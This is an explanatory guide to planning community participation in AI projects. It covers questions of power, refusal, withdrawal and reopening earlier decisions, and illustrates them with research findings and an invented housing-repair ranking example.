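# Questions to Ask Before Running Community Participation in an AI Project: Power, Refusal, Withdrawal and Influence on Earlier Decisions

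## The seventeen questions and where they come from

Participatory AI means involving people outside the technical team in building or governing an AI system, especially the people the system affects. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025), a study of how researchers recruit such people, covers projects ranging from tools for Wikipedia editors to an electronic marketplace for farmers in Uganda. The project team is the researchers, developers, funders and managers who start and run a project. Participants are the people the team invites because the system affects them or because they know the setting it will work in. Affected people are everyone the system may act on, including the many who will never attend a workshop.

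A team that "runs participation" usually writes an invitation, books a room or a video call, shows people a prototype or a set of options, and writes up what they said. If the team listens but keeps every decision for itself, the exercise is a consultation. By the day of the workshop, the team has normally chosen the problem and found the money, and it may already hold the data. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, observed that AI developers rarely bring in users' views before it is too late to substantially change the models or their underlying data.

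Suppose, as an invented example, that a housing association wants a model to rank its tenants' repair requests by urgency. It signs with a supplier, exports five years of repair logs, and only then invites tenants to a meeting. The tenants can discuss the wording of the reporting form, but they will struggle to discuss whether the logs miss damp in flats where people gave up reporting it, or whether the association needs two more plumbers instead of a ranking. This can happen even if everyone at the meeting behaves well, because the association scheduled the meeting after making decisions that are hard to reverse.

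### The list

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, wrote a set of questions for teams at the planning stage. Abeba Birhane, then at the Mozilla Foundation and University College Dublin, did the work during an internship at DeepMind, and the six co-authors worked at DeepMind and Google. Their Appendix A has seventeen questions, which come to this in plainer words:

1. Do the goals behind the participation serve the community's interests?
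2. How will the team build trust with the people it involves?
3. Where people distrust the team, does the team understand the history and social structures behind that, such as racism?
4. What will the team do about the power gap between itself and the participants?
5. What will it do about power gaps among the participants?
6. How will the two sides keep their conversation open and honest?
7. By what mechanism can participants challenge the existence of the tool, beyond helping to make it safer or more useful?
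8. How can people disagree within the process?
9. What is it like to take part?
10. What do participants own, and what do they gain?
11. What makes the process more than a heap of individual experiences?
12. Will the team meet the community once, or keep coming back?
13. At which phase of development do communities come in?
14. Could participants refuse or withdraw without direct or indirect harm to themselves or their communities?
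15. Can participation alter decisions from earlier phases?
16. Can the team change where its data come from or how it curates them, and collect data again, because of what participants tell it?
17. Can it change its plans for evaluating performance or harms for the same reason?

Seven of these questions matter most to a plan: 4 and 5 on power, 7 on the tool's existence, 14 on refusal and withdrawal, and 15 to 17 on earlier decisions, data and evaluation. A team can improve a weak answer to several of the other questions during the project, for instance by adding a meeting or explaining itself better. But it will struggle to give people a say over the data after it has spent the data budget, or to let someone withdraw fully after their records have been used to train a model.

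Question 14 covers two acts, refusal and withdrawal. Refusal is declining to take part, give data or accept the tool, alone or as a group. Withdrawal is leaving after joining, with or without taking back what one contributed. Birhane and colleagues put the question in the past tense ("Did participants have the opportunity"), as though the project were already finished and a team could report the answer but no longer change it.

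The order in which a team has to settle these questions also differs from their numbering. The team has to decide early whether participants may reject the tool, because promising a funder a working model already rules that out. Power gaps come next, because they determine whether anyone will dare to use the right to object. The terms on which people can stay out or leave follow, and then the reopening of data and evaluation plans.

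Birhane and colleagues offer the list as an aid to a reflexive exercise and state that it is not an exhaustive checklist. A reflexive question is one that a team asks itself about its own aims, power and methods, to prompt thought rather than certify compliance. They chose this form because what makes participation meaningful changes with the setting, so some projects will need questions that the list lacks, and because the field has no agreed minimum standard for judging the answers. They think the exercise matters most when the call for participation comes from researchers, technologists and institutions in positions of power. Most of them work for such institutions themselves.

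The drawback of this choice is that nobody can fail a reflexive exercise. A team can think hard about its power over tenants, write a candid page about it, and carry on as before. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about participatory design in general: given existing power structures, reflexivity may not be enough to put participants' values at the centre. So the questions are useful only if a "no" affects the plan.

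### Why so many of the questions are about power

The idea that people should help design the technology they live with took shape in the workplace. In the 1970s, Scandinavian trade unions feared that computers would replace or deskill their members. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces participatory design to the projects that unions and researchers set up in response. The workers in those projects had unions that could bargain with their employers. Participatory design is also still the name for a second approach, which large American companies took up in the 1970s and 80s to develop better office products faster and at lower cost. Birhane and colleagues note that the people who helped these companies did not have to benefit.

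Participatory action research is another predecessor, and Data & Society dates it earlier than the Scandinavian work. In this approach, the community identifies the problem and researchers follow its lead, so people help shape the research question as well as the product.

The best-known image of citizen participation is the ladder that the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described in 1969. It runs from manipulation at the bottom, through token forms such as consultation, to citizen control at the top. Arnstein wrote that without a redistribution of power, participation is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", and that it allows those in charge to claim they considered every side. Birhane and colleagues add an earlier example from colonial Africa, where British administrators in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs to make their orders appear to have local consent. This is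 co-optation, which means using people's participation to legitimise, or profit from, something they did not choose.

Mona Sloane and three co-authors applied the charge to machine learning in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first posted in 2020. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and warned against "participation-washing", where the word "participation" hides harmful conditions that remain unchanged. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed staff at commercial AI labs for *Going public*, and two interviewees brought up the term themselves when discussing obstacles to involving the public.

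Participation-washing can happen without cynicism. The housing association in the invented case might sincerely want to hear from its tenants and still end up writing "we consulted tenants" in a report about a system no tenant could have stopped. Questions 7 and 15 help a team check a vague suspicion of participation-washing against its own contracts and timetable.

### What a team wants participation for

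In their Appendix B, Birhane and colleagues sort participation by purpose into three overlapping modes. They do not match the modes to the seventeen questions, but many of the matches are clear from their descriptions.

When the purpose is algorithmic performance, people improve a component that the team has already specified, usually by labelling, cleaning or supplying data. The roles are fixed and the tasks are small. Participants often cannot see the larger system and may not know how their work affects it. The work can still be valuable. For example, one research team hired young people who had formerly been in gangs to interpret Twitter posts that outsiders would have misread. In the housing case, tenants would sort old repair requests into urgent and less urgent. The association could tell them honestly how often it wants them, what it pays and how to stop. It would have to answer no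 to questions 7 and 15. Question 16 is a partial exception, because tenants who label the logs may notice what is missing from them, but the association decides whether to collect new data.

Participation for process improvement covers co-design, focus groups, user studies and similar methods. Participants can influence the design and sometimes the goals, and both sides may benefit, but the designers still set the agenda and the outer limits. Birhane and colleagues say explicitly that people in this mode cannot ask whether the service should exist or challenge the imbalance of power around it. That rules out question 7 and limits question 4 to how meetings are run, including who chairs, who gets paid and whose words go in the minutes. Questions 15 to 17 still apply within those limits. For example, tenants might persuade the association to test the model separately on requests made by telephone,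 if it has kept time and money for the extra test.

Collective exploration starts from a community's own needs, and the group may discard the project if it conflicts with them. All seven questions about power, exit and earlier decisions can get a real answer in this mode. It requires a long timetable, money and physical meeting space, and its results may not show up in financial terms. Birhane and colleagues say this mode is rare in AI and fits badly with a research culture that prizes efficiency, novelty and beating the previous best score. Their case studies include Masakhane, a volunteer network for African-language translation, but their example of participation from start to finish is the Māori effort to keep control of Māori language data. Even this mode does not resolve question 5 because, as they warn, the word "community" can hide differences of power.

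The more limited modes of participation are still legitimate. Paying tenants to correct labels is decent. The team goes wrong if it describes that work to them, or to its funder, as shaping the future of the repair service.

### How much participants got to decide, as of 2023

Delgado and colleagues looked at what published projects had done. They searched the ACM Digital Library and the main AI conferences for papers that described using participatory methods to design an AI system, and ended up with 80. They also approached 23 of the papers' authors and interviewed 12.

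To compare the projects, Delgado and colleagues built a framework from nine older traditions, including participatory design and deliberation theory. It has four questions (why participation is needed, what is on the table, who is involved, what form it takes) and four modes. The modes are defined by how much say people have, not by what the team wants from them. A team that *consults* people collects their preferences, for example a ranking of policies. A team that *includes* people has them deliberate about options it has defined in advance. People *collaborate* when they help create the candidate designs, and they *own* the project when they shape the procedure as well as the outcome. Delgado and colleagues do not treat ownership as the right goal for every project, but they want teams to state which mode they mean.

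| What happened in the project | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| People helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leads chose who took part | 74 |
| The team drew out preferences or values, for instance by survey, interview or role-play | 68 |
| The team met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| People had input on the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
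| People took part in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| The team found participants through a relationship with their community | 6 |
| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |
| People could rule out AI as a solution | 0 |
| People discussed the participatory process, and their own role in it, early on | 0 |

In the typical project, the team asked people for their preferences once, after fixing the project's purpose, and applied the answers to the interface. Nearly all of these teams would have answered question 13 with "late" and question 15 with "hardly".

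The count of zero for ruling out AI cannot show that no community ever stopped a project. The search looked for papers about designing AI systems, and a team whose participants had persuaded it not to build one would probably have had no such paper to publish. This problem affects the count of 8 for scope and purpose much less, if at all. All the figures rest on the teams' own accounts, and the search may have missed work outside computing venues.

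The interviews help explain the numbers. Researchers described fixed timelines, short funding, pressure to publish and, in companies, targets set from the top. Often they could discuss with people how to deploy AI, but not whether to. One researcher admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought two hours was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues argue that this is not always true, because a token exercise can strengthen those who already have power or replace something better.

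Many teams worked with the affected people only indirectly or not at all. Some used human stand-ins. Educators role-played children to help design a robot, actors trained to play patients tested a health counselling bot, and one company turned to employees whose backgrounds resembled those of the group it had in mind. On other teams, user experience specialists acted as intermediaries between the participants and the engineers. One technical interviewee recalled hardly getting to talk to the participants.

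Other teams trained a model on people's stated preferences and let it vote in those people's place. In one project on allocating resources, participants changed their minds while the team was still questioning them. Some at first favoured their own neighbourhood but later gave weight to poverty rates elsewhere. A model trained on the early answers would have kept voting for views the participants no longer held.

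A stand-in can bring useful knowledge. For example, a housing officer who has handled complaints for ten years knows a lot about repairs. But the officer cannot refuse on a tenant's behalf, is paid by the housing association, and will not be the one waiting for a boiler repair.

### Newer counts

Later figures look far better at first sight. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects, building on the 95 that Magana Arango and Shilton reviewed in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*. People took part in formulating the problem in 85 projects, in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57. They took part in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in only 9.

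The share rises from 8 in 80 to 85 in 131 mostly because the two samples were selected differently. Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed a mechanism through which people could influence decisions, and excluded projects that only ran user tests. Much of what Delgado and colleagues counted would not have qualified. Mushkani also warns that the figures describe the collection and are not estimates of how common each practice is. Still, dozens of projects have documented early involvement, so a team can show a manager who calls it unrealistic that it is feasible.

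Kim and colleagues applied the four modes from the 2023 review to 37 projects, placing some in more than one mode. They coded 9 as consulting, 16 as including, 11 as collaborating and 10 as owning. They had picked the projects for variety, so these counts don't show how common each mode is in the field either. They also counted who initiated recruitment, which bears more directly on power. Researchers initiated it in 24 of the projects and participants in 5.

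None of these studies repeats the 2023 review on a comparable sample, so three years later it is still the best available picture of published research. The review has little on companies, but *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) addresses them by comparing 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and 10 interviews. The guidance recommends involving people to rebalance decision power, among other benefits. The practitioners mostly reported involving them for commercial reasons, such as customer value and compliance with rules.

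## Preparing the answers before anyone is recruited

A "no" can change a plan only if someone has written the answer in a form that could turn out to be false. Most first answers are not written that way. Question 15, for example, is whether participation can alter decisions from earlier phases. "We will listen to concerns" is a weak answer because a team could hear every concern, change nothing, and still claim to have kept that promise.

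Outsiders can check an answer if it states what the team promises, who has the authority to deliver it, the deadline, and what evidence would show that the team kept its word. In the invented housing project, a strong answer to question 15 might read: "Until 30 June, tenants can ask us to add or replace a source of data. The head of repairs will agree to any change that costs up to £15,000, and the board will vote on anything more expensive at its next meeting. We will answer each request in writing within two weeks and publish the answers." A tenant who writes on 1 May and has heard nothing by the end of the month can then show that the association broke its promise to answer within two weeks.

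The easiest step to skip is checking that whoever makes a promise to participants has the authority to keep it. An engagement officer may promise in good faith that tenants can change the data, then learn that only the finance director can release the money for the changes.

An answer can be strong even if it offers participants little influence. For example, organizers might say, "Nothing about the model can change, but tenants will decide the wording of the reporting form by March." People can then judge whether taking part is worth an evening, and some will reasonably decide not to come.

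Here are answers to five more of the questions, all invented for the same project:

| Question | Weak answer | Answer that tenants could check |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Power gap between team and participants | "We treat everyone as equals" | By March, the board pays the tenants' association £3,000 to hire an adviser of its own choice. Evidence: the payment and the adviser's contract |
| 5. Power gaps among participants | "Everyone will have a voice" | Before each joint meeting, the engagement officer holds a separate session for tenants who report repairs only by telephone. Evidence: attendance figures, and notes that those tenants have approved |
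| 7. Existence of the tool | "Tenants can raise any issue" | In May, before it orders the software, the board votes on any written case against it. Evidence: the minutes, with reasons |
| 16. Data | "We take gaps in the data seriously" | Until 30 June, the head of repairs holds £12,000 for inspecting flats with few reported repairs. Evidence: the budget line and the inspection records |
| 17. Evaluation | "We will test for fairness" | Before the November pilot, the analyst runs up to three extra tests that tenants choose. Evidence: the published results, good or bad |

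Another project could borrow the format but not the content. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues note that general-purpose checklists can lack the relevance or specificity teams need to use them.

### Rewording question 14

Birhane and colleagues ask in question 14 whether participants had the chance to refuse or withdraw without harm. For planning, the team has to move the question into the future and split it, because refusing and withdrawing have consequences at different times. For the housing project, that gives:

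- If a tenant says no to the invitation, what will happen to that tenant's repairs and tenancy, and who guarantees it?
- If a tenant leaves in April, July or December, what can the association still return or delete on each of those dates?
- If most of an estate declines, will the estate get a worse service?

The second version needs dates because an analyst can easily delete a row from a spreadsheet, but can't easily remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The third is there because the original wording also covers harm to communities. The past tense is useful again at the end of the project, when the people who refused or left can answer for themselves.

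### The invented project in detail

The housing association owns 6,000 homes and receives about 20,000 repair requests a year, by telephone and through an online portal. Call handlers give each request an urgency code. A city grant of £150,000 is paying for "a faster repairs service" on one estate, Millbrook, and the grant agreement does not mention AI. The association's licence for its housing software has three years left. The software supplier sells a ranking model as an add-on, and the licence bars other suppliers' models.

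In the opening example, the association signed before it invited tenants. In this version, it begins in January, four months before the board decides whether to order the add-on. If the board says yes, the association will export five years of repair logs at the end of June, the supplier will train the model in September, and a six-month pilot will start in November.

### The decision list

A decision list is a written list of the project's decisions that shows which are open, which the team can reopen at a stated cost, and which are closed. A team can draw one up in an afternoon or two:

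1. Collect the decisions. Read the funding bid, the supplier's specification and the data request, and write down every choice in them. Include the defaults that nobody remembers choosing.
2. Beside each decision, write the present plan and whatever already depends on it, such as a signature or money spent.
3. Mark it. "Open" means that a change costs little more than the time to discuss it. "Reopenable" means that someone can still change it, at a price in money and weeks. "Closed" means that nobody in the project can change it, and the list should give the reason.
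4. Name the person or body who can change it. "The project team" is too vague, since a tenant would not know whom to write to.
5. Add the date on which the mark will change. Open decisions close when someone signs an order or trains a model.
6. Send the list out with the invitation, so that people see it before they agree to come.

For the invented project, the list in January looks like this:

| Decision | Present plan | Mark | Who can change it, and at what cost |
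|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Rank repair requests by urgency | Open until May | The board, by a vote before it orders the add-on |
| Target variable (what the model learns to predict) | The urgency code a call handler would give | Open until the end of June | The head of repairs, after a few hours of discussion |
| Data source | Five years of repair logs | Reopenable until the end of June | The head of repairs; £12,000 and six weeks to inspect flats with few reports |
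| Exclusion rules (which records the analyst drops) | Drop duplicates and cancelled requests | Open until September | The data analyst; half a day |
| Labels (the answers attached to past requests) | The codes that call handlers typed at the time | Reopenable until September | The head of repairs; £9,000 and four weeks for tenants and plumbers to re-code 1,000 requests |
| Model type | The supplier's standard ranking model | Closed | Nobody at the association, because of the licence |
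| Metric (the number by which the team judges the model) | Share of emergencies that land in the top tenth of the ranking | Open until September | The head of repairs; no cost |
| Threshold (the score that triggers a same-day visit) | The top 10% of requests | Reopenable, even after launch | The head of repairs; about £40,000 a year for each extra 5% of requests |
| Pilot site | Millbrook | Closed | Nobody at the association, because the grant covers only Millbrook |
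| Deployment | All 6,000 homes after the pilot | Open until the pilot ends | The board, by a vote on the pilot's results |

The rows depend on one another. If tenants persuade the board in May to spend the money on two more plumbers, the other nine rows no longer apply, so it makes little sense to hold a workshop on thresholds in March. The target variable and the labels are easy to confuse. Tenants might agree with the head of repairs that "urgent" should mean "likely to cause harm within a week". If the association then trains the model on the call handlers' old codes, the model will reproduce the call handlers' judgments, including any habit of taking polite callers less seriously.

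The exclusion rules may be one of the most important rows, even though they look like a technical detail. Some cancelled requests come from tenants who gave up waiting and fixed the problem themselves, or lived with it. An analyst who drops those records removes some of the service's worst failures from the data. Restoring the records takes half a day, but that will happen only if somebody mentions the exclusion rules to tenants.

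Deployment is where a stop condition would go, meaning a finding or vote, agreed in advance, that ends or pauses the project.

A careful reader will spot certain faults in a decision list. Every row may be marked open with no price given, which usually means that nobody has asked the supplier what changes would cost. The people named in the last column may never have seen the list. The closed rows may also cover exactly what tenants complain about, leaving open only trivial matters such as the colour of the form.

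### When to ask, and how to pay for it

The first pass has to come before a grant or contract fixes the scope, which is difficult even for researchers who want to do this. In *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, a review of human-computer interaction research, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) describe having to fit their ideals into funded research with limited time and money. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, found that companies typically involve a product's users only after finalising its core features.

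In *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026), researchers in the Netherlands began participation before any system had a purpose or design criteria, so participants had no existing plan to approve. Thirteen women and non-binary people of colour and five municipal policy workers took part in a series of eight sessions about healthcare. The 13 first told their own experiences and drew up rules together, then decided whether, where and how AI should be involved. The researchers offer this as a worked example and did not test whether it leads to better systems.

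*Reflective Questions for a Decolonial PD Process*, a booklet for participatory designers, goes further by recommending that designers build a relationship with the community before planning anything, and that they settle the project's goal, framing and phases together. One of its prompts, which is also a good question for a funder, is whether the designer is willing to postpone or cancel an activity that might harm the community.

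The housing association should go through the list again before it exports the data, before the supplier trains the model, and before the pilot and the full launch, because the marks on the list go out of date. A decision that was open in January may have closed by June without anybody choosing to close it, for instance because the supplier needed a data format by a certain date.

Funding is awkward because a team often has no budget until the funder approves a plan, and by then the plan is already written. A funder can avoid this by paying for a short planning phase and leaving the choice of tool until afterwards. A team can also use money it already has for tenant or patient engagement. A third option is a contract with a paid first stage and a clause that lets the buyer leave without a penalty when it ends. This option is the riskiest, since both sides will have invested in going ahead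 by the end of that stage.

The sums are small. If eight tenants each attend three two-hour planning meetings, read for an hour before each one, and receive £20 an hour, the association would pay them £1,440. Childcare and interpreters would add £600, bringing the total to £2,040, less than 1.5% of its grant.

Payment can also harm participants by affecting their benefits. Residents of the Netherlands who receive benefits can earn only a limited amount before this happens, so the researchers in *AI From the Margins (AIM)* made sure that their payments did not affect participants' benefits. A housing association has even more reason to check, because a tenant who loses benefits may fall behind on the rent. The researchers also held the sessions in a community centre in the participants' neighbourhood and provided food.

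### Who writes the answers

A team that prepares the answers alone can finish quickly, and it knows the contract. But it understands little about what a tenant risks by refusing, and it will tend to mark decisions as closed when it would rather not discuss them.

A community partner, such as the tenants' association, can correct both faults. But it may hesitate to object if the landlord pays for its office, and its most active members may not resemble the tenants who never report anything.

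An outside reader, perhaps someone from another housing association or a university, has less to lose and doesn't need to know the estate. Their job is to go through each answer and ask, "How would I find out in December whether you did this?"

Using all three in turn is probably best. The team drafts the list because it has the documents, the community partner changes it and adds its own promises, and the outside reader sends back anything that nobody could check. If there is money for only one of the two outsiders, it should go to the community partner, because an outside reader can improve the wording of a promise but is unlikely to know which promises are missing.

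### Whether prompts and checklists change what teams do

This preparation assumes that writing answers down affects behaviour. Other professions have had mixed results with this. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a series of airline crashes in the 1980s that resulted from the misuse of checklists. Pilots had skipped or combined items they thought other checks already covered. Surgeons at first refused to use their checklists.

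The same researchers designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The practitioners thought a checklist could formalise ad-hoc efforts and give more influence to the few people pushing for fairness, provided it fitted their workflow and the organisation backed it. These were only expectations, from people who were helping to design the checklist. Madaio and colleagues criticised yes-or-no items for making complicated decisions look like simple compliance, and suggested that the main benefit of a checklist may be to prompt discussion that would not otherwise happen.

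A statement of principles alone seems to have very little effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an experiment in which McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers moral dilemmas from software work. They found no evidence that the code of ethics of the ACM, the main professional body for computing, influenced the participants' decisions.

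Toolkits are more practical, but they tend to help least with the hardest of the seven questions. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits. Many called for involving a wide range of people but mostly supported technical work by individual specialists. Few gave any guidance on how to bring other people in or how to deal with power inside an organisation.

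The makers of these tools rarely checked whether the tools worked. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) covers 37 publications about 27 tools. Most of the evaluations concerned usability. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as a causal link between using a tool and its intended result. Usability does not establish effectiveness, because developers can find a tool pleasant to use and still build the same product as before.

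Researchers have continued to evaluate tools by ratings. Developers who tried a reflection tool in *PerspectiveCoach* (2026) gave it an average of 4.74 out of 5 for helping them consider other perspectives. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (2026), 30 design and product professionals watched two videos about a toolkit and rated it highly. Those ratings don't support causal conclusions, and the researchers drew none.

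Deng and colleagues found that practitioners now adopt checklists and toolkits more often than they did a few years ago, and adapt them to their own work. But 106 of the 161 studies in the review relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. The evidence that companies use these tools is therefore much better than the evidence that the tools have any effect.

Two recent experiments give some idea of what a prompt can achieve. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI. Some read ordinary stories about AI harms, while others read vivid, surprising ones about the kind of system they build. The second group spent about ten times as long identifying harms and found five times as many new categories. One of the vivid stories, written by a language model, would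 suit the housing association well. In it, a maintenance system detects that hardly anyone uses a building's accessibility lift and delays repairs, until the one disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours.

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 participants and compared teams with and without AI help. The help improved assessments of a chatbot companion but made little difference for a system that allocates kidneys, perhaps because that task needs specialist knowledge. Repairs may be more like kidney allocation, since much of what matters about a damp flat is known only to the tenant and the plumber.

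Both experiments measured how well people thought about harms during a session, and neither followed the products afterwards. So there is fair evidence that a good prompt makes people notice more, but hardly any that they then build something different. This is the best argument for putting a name, a date and a budget into each answer, because the £12,000 for inspections is still there even if the reflection wears off by the following week.

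### The objection that teams mark their own work

A team that writes its own answers also decides whether they are good enough, which can let incomplete answers through. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025, a large language technology conference where authors answer 23 questions about their own papers. In the main track, 53% of authors did not discuss the potential risks of their work. Authors who answer "no" to an item that applies to them are supposed to explain why, but in nearly 45% of 2,074 such cases they wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing.

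Word count is a crude measure, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge, because ten words can be enough, but an empty box gives the reader no explanation. The authors apparently knew the conference would publish their answers, so publicity alone did not make them careful.

In 2023, Nahar and colleagues observed meetings in only one organisation, where a governance team had put considerable effort into assessment templates. Data scientists there largely ignored the templates, and one team filled them in after the work was done, purely to show clients that it had complied.

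*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, acknowledges that checklists encourage box-ticking, so it has groups debate the items and decide which are the most serious. Debate should help when people tick boxes out of boredom, but it does much less about a shared interest, because colleagues who all need the launch to go ahead can still agree on the convenient answer.

Jinnath and Zhao propose stricter rules that would require authors to fill in explanations and reviewers to look harder at the question on risks. Nobody has tested these changes on the EMNLP checklist yet. The first is easy to adopt, although people can fill a box with padding. The second is more promising, but a housing association would have to find and pay an independent reviewer, while a conference already has them.

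For the housing project, the best reply is to make the marking depend less on judgement. Anyone with the minutes can check whether the housing association's board voted in May, but outsiders can't tell whether the association reflected sincerely on its power over tenants. The housing association could still choose promises that are easy to keep, so the tenants' association should be able to add its own and to withhold its name from the project if the board rejects them. The tenants' association should also keep its own copy of the decision list and note on it when to ask for the minutes.

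## Can participants say the tool should not exist?

Many teams unknowingly answer question 7, on whether participants can challenge the tool's existence, in the invitation. If the housing association in the invented example asks its tenants "How can we make the ranking fair?", the meeting is only about how to improve the ranking. A tenant who wants no ranking at all can still say so, and someone may write it down, but nobody has to act on it.

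Teams need to ask this question early because almost everything they do afterwards makes a "no" harder to accept. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) traces many failures of public-sector AI to choices teams made while formulating the problem, and notes that teams that have invested in an idea may be reluctant to explore others. A community advocate quoted in the paper described how easily involvement is delayed until "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created". Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection system for over two years before realising that it had falsely flagged over 90% of its cases.

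Participation can add to this momentum. Gautam (2024) argues in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* that co-designing an AI system reinforces the belief that AI is necessary or inevitable, even if the participants are critical of other AI systems. After spending six evenings improving a ranking, tenants will find it awkward to say they never wanted one.

### From an agenda item to a veto

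The weakest mechanism is an agenda item. Participants get time to discuss whether the tool should exist before anyone shows them a prototype, and the minutes record what they said. Before committing the money, the funder only has to allow the discussion. The agency has to send somebody who can report the answer to the people in charge. An agenda item fails when the chair treats each objection as a request for a feature. The minutes then list a fix beside every concern, and a reader cannot tell that people opposed the tool, even if half the room did.

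A formal advisory opinion is stronger if the decision-maker has a duty to reply. The group deliberates without the team present and writes down its advice, and the decision-maker has to answer in writing, with reasons, before taking the next step that would be hard to reverse. This requires more of the agency, which has to share the supplier's specification and price, give the group several weeks, and hold back the order until it has replied. The funder has to accept the delay. The reply also has to address the group's main point. If the advice is "stop, and in any case remove age", an agency can write at length about age without addressing whether to stop. The housing association's promise that its board will vote in May on any written case against the software, and record its reasons, belongs at this level.

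With a stop condition, the decision-maker commits itself before it knows the result. For the invented project, the condition might be: "The pilot ends if, after three months, the ranking misses a larger share of emergencies on Millbrook than the call handlers missed in the same months last year." The agency needs a practical measure, someone other than the supplier to take it, and a contract it can leave. The funder has to agree in advance that a stopped pilot is an acceptable use of its grant.

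A stop condition should also cover unclear evidence, which is common in a short pilot. A workable condition gives a number, such as the largest difference in error rates between two groups that the board will tolerate, and how sure the board wants to be. "Stop if we find discrimination" is too lenient, because a small sample may not reveal much and the project could continue on thin data, while "Stop unless we can rule out discrimination" is too strict, because no sample rules it out completely and nearly every project would end.

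Participants with a veto can stop the project. The agency gives up a power, which the law may not allow a public body to do, and the funder accepts that its money may not produce a tool. The two sides also have to settle who votes, by what majority, and whether a veto ends the project or only the present version of it. Vetoes are most natural where participants supply something the project needs. In the Masakhane translation network, where volunteers provide the data and build the models, Birhane and colleagues describe public agendas that members vote on and forums in which they can veto or voice objections. A landlord could offer tenants a narrower veto, letting them block the purchase of the ranking software while the board kept its legal responsibility for repairs.

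Participants should know before the first meeting which of these powers they have. An agency that offers only an agenda item can say so. People who believe they have a veto and later learn that they had only an agenda item are unlikely to come back. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, recommends written terms of reference that set out the scope, timeframe, authority and boundaries of a deliberation, and a charter that includes fallback procedures. It also recommends a log of arguments, judgements and counter-judgements.

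### What to compare the tool with

People can judge a proposal to build nothing only if they know what would happen instead. Over eight months, Kawakami and colleagues worked with 32 people from four American public agencies and three advocacy groups to produce 132 questions for an agency to discuss before it decides whether to go ahead with a project. The group included seven agency leaders, seven developers or analysts, seven frontline decision-makers and eleven community advocates. Some of the questions are about whether there is evidence that the problem exists and that technology could remedy it. For another, the agency imagines that the tool does its job perfectly and looks for problems this would create elsewhere. For instance, a tool that ranked repairs perfectly would always put emergencies first, so a dripping tap might never be fixed.

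One analyst in the study worried about an "unexamined belief that an algorithm is always an improvement". The remedy is to compare the tool with at least two other options: keeping the present system, and spending the same money on something that isn't AI. Gautam adds that exploring such alternatives can bring up organisational problems that no technology will fix, and show participants where they do need AI.

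The housing association's comparison might look like this, with invented figures for a full year across all 6,000 homes. Of the 20,000 requests, 600 are real emergencies, and the association can afford same-day visits for 2,000.

| Option | Extra cost | Same-day visits | Emergencies visited the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present system | None | 2,000 | 450 |
| Ranking model, if the supplier's figures hold | £80,000 | 2,000 | 510 |
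| Two more plumbers | £80,000 | 4,000 | 540 |

On these figures the plumbers do better than the model, but the result depends on an assumption that tenants should question. The plumbers' 2,000 extra visits have to reach more than 60 emergencies, or 3% of the visits, to beat the model. Only 150 of the 18,000 requests that currently get no same-day visit are emergencies, which is less than 1%, so 2,000 visits chosen at random would reach about 17. The plumbers do better than the model only if the call handlers are good at picking out the next most urgent cases. The association can check that before May by sampling last year's requests that just missed a same-day visit and reading what the plumbers found when they arrived.

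Keeping the present system also harms people, because it leaves 150 emergencies waiting. None of the three options helps tenants who have given up reporting damp. Inspecting flats with few reports would cost £12,000 and might help those tenants more than either the model or the plumbers.

Kawakami and colleagues suggest a process for such discussions. A facilitator chooses the topics and the people, and the group works through selected questions. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the remaining tasks, and the main counter-arguments with a reply to each. The agency publishes the report and invites comments. An earlier draft of the process required consensus, but participants thought that impractical and unnecessary.

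The guidebook only partly answers question 7. Community advocates helped write it, but the current version is for use inside agencies, so most affected people would first see a recommendation after staff had agreed on it. A housing association could correct this by including tenants in the workshop. It is unknown whether the process leads agencies to drop bad proposals. The agencies were still planning to pilot the guidebook when Kawakami and colleagues published it.

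### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's attempt to build a model for checking welfare applications shows what can happen when an advisory group says no. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants, and described the case in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

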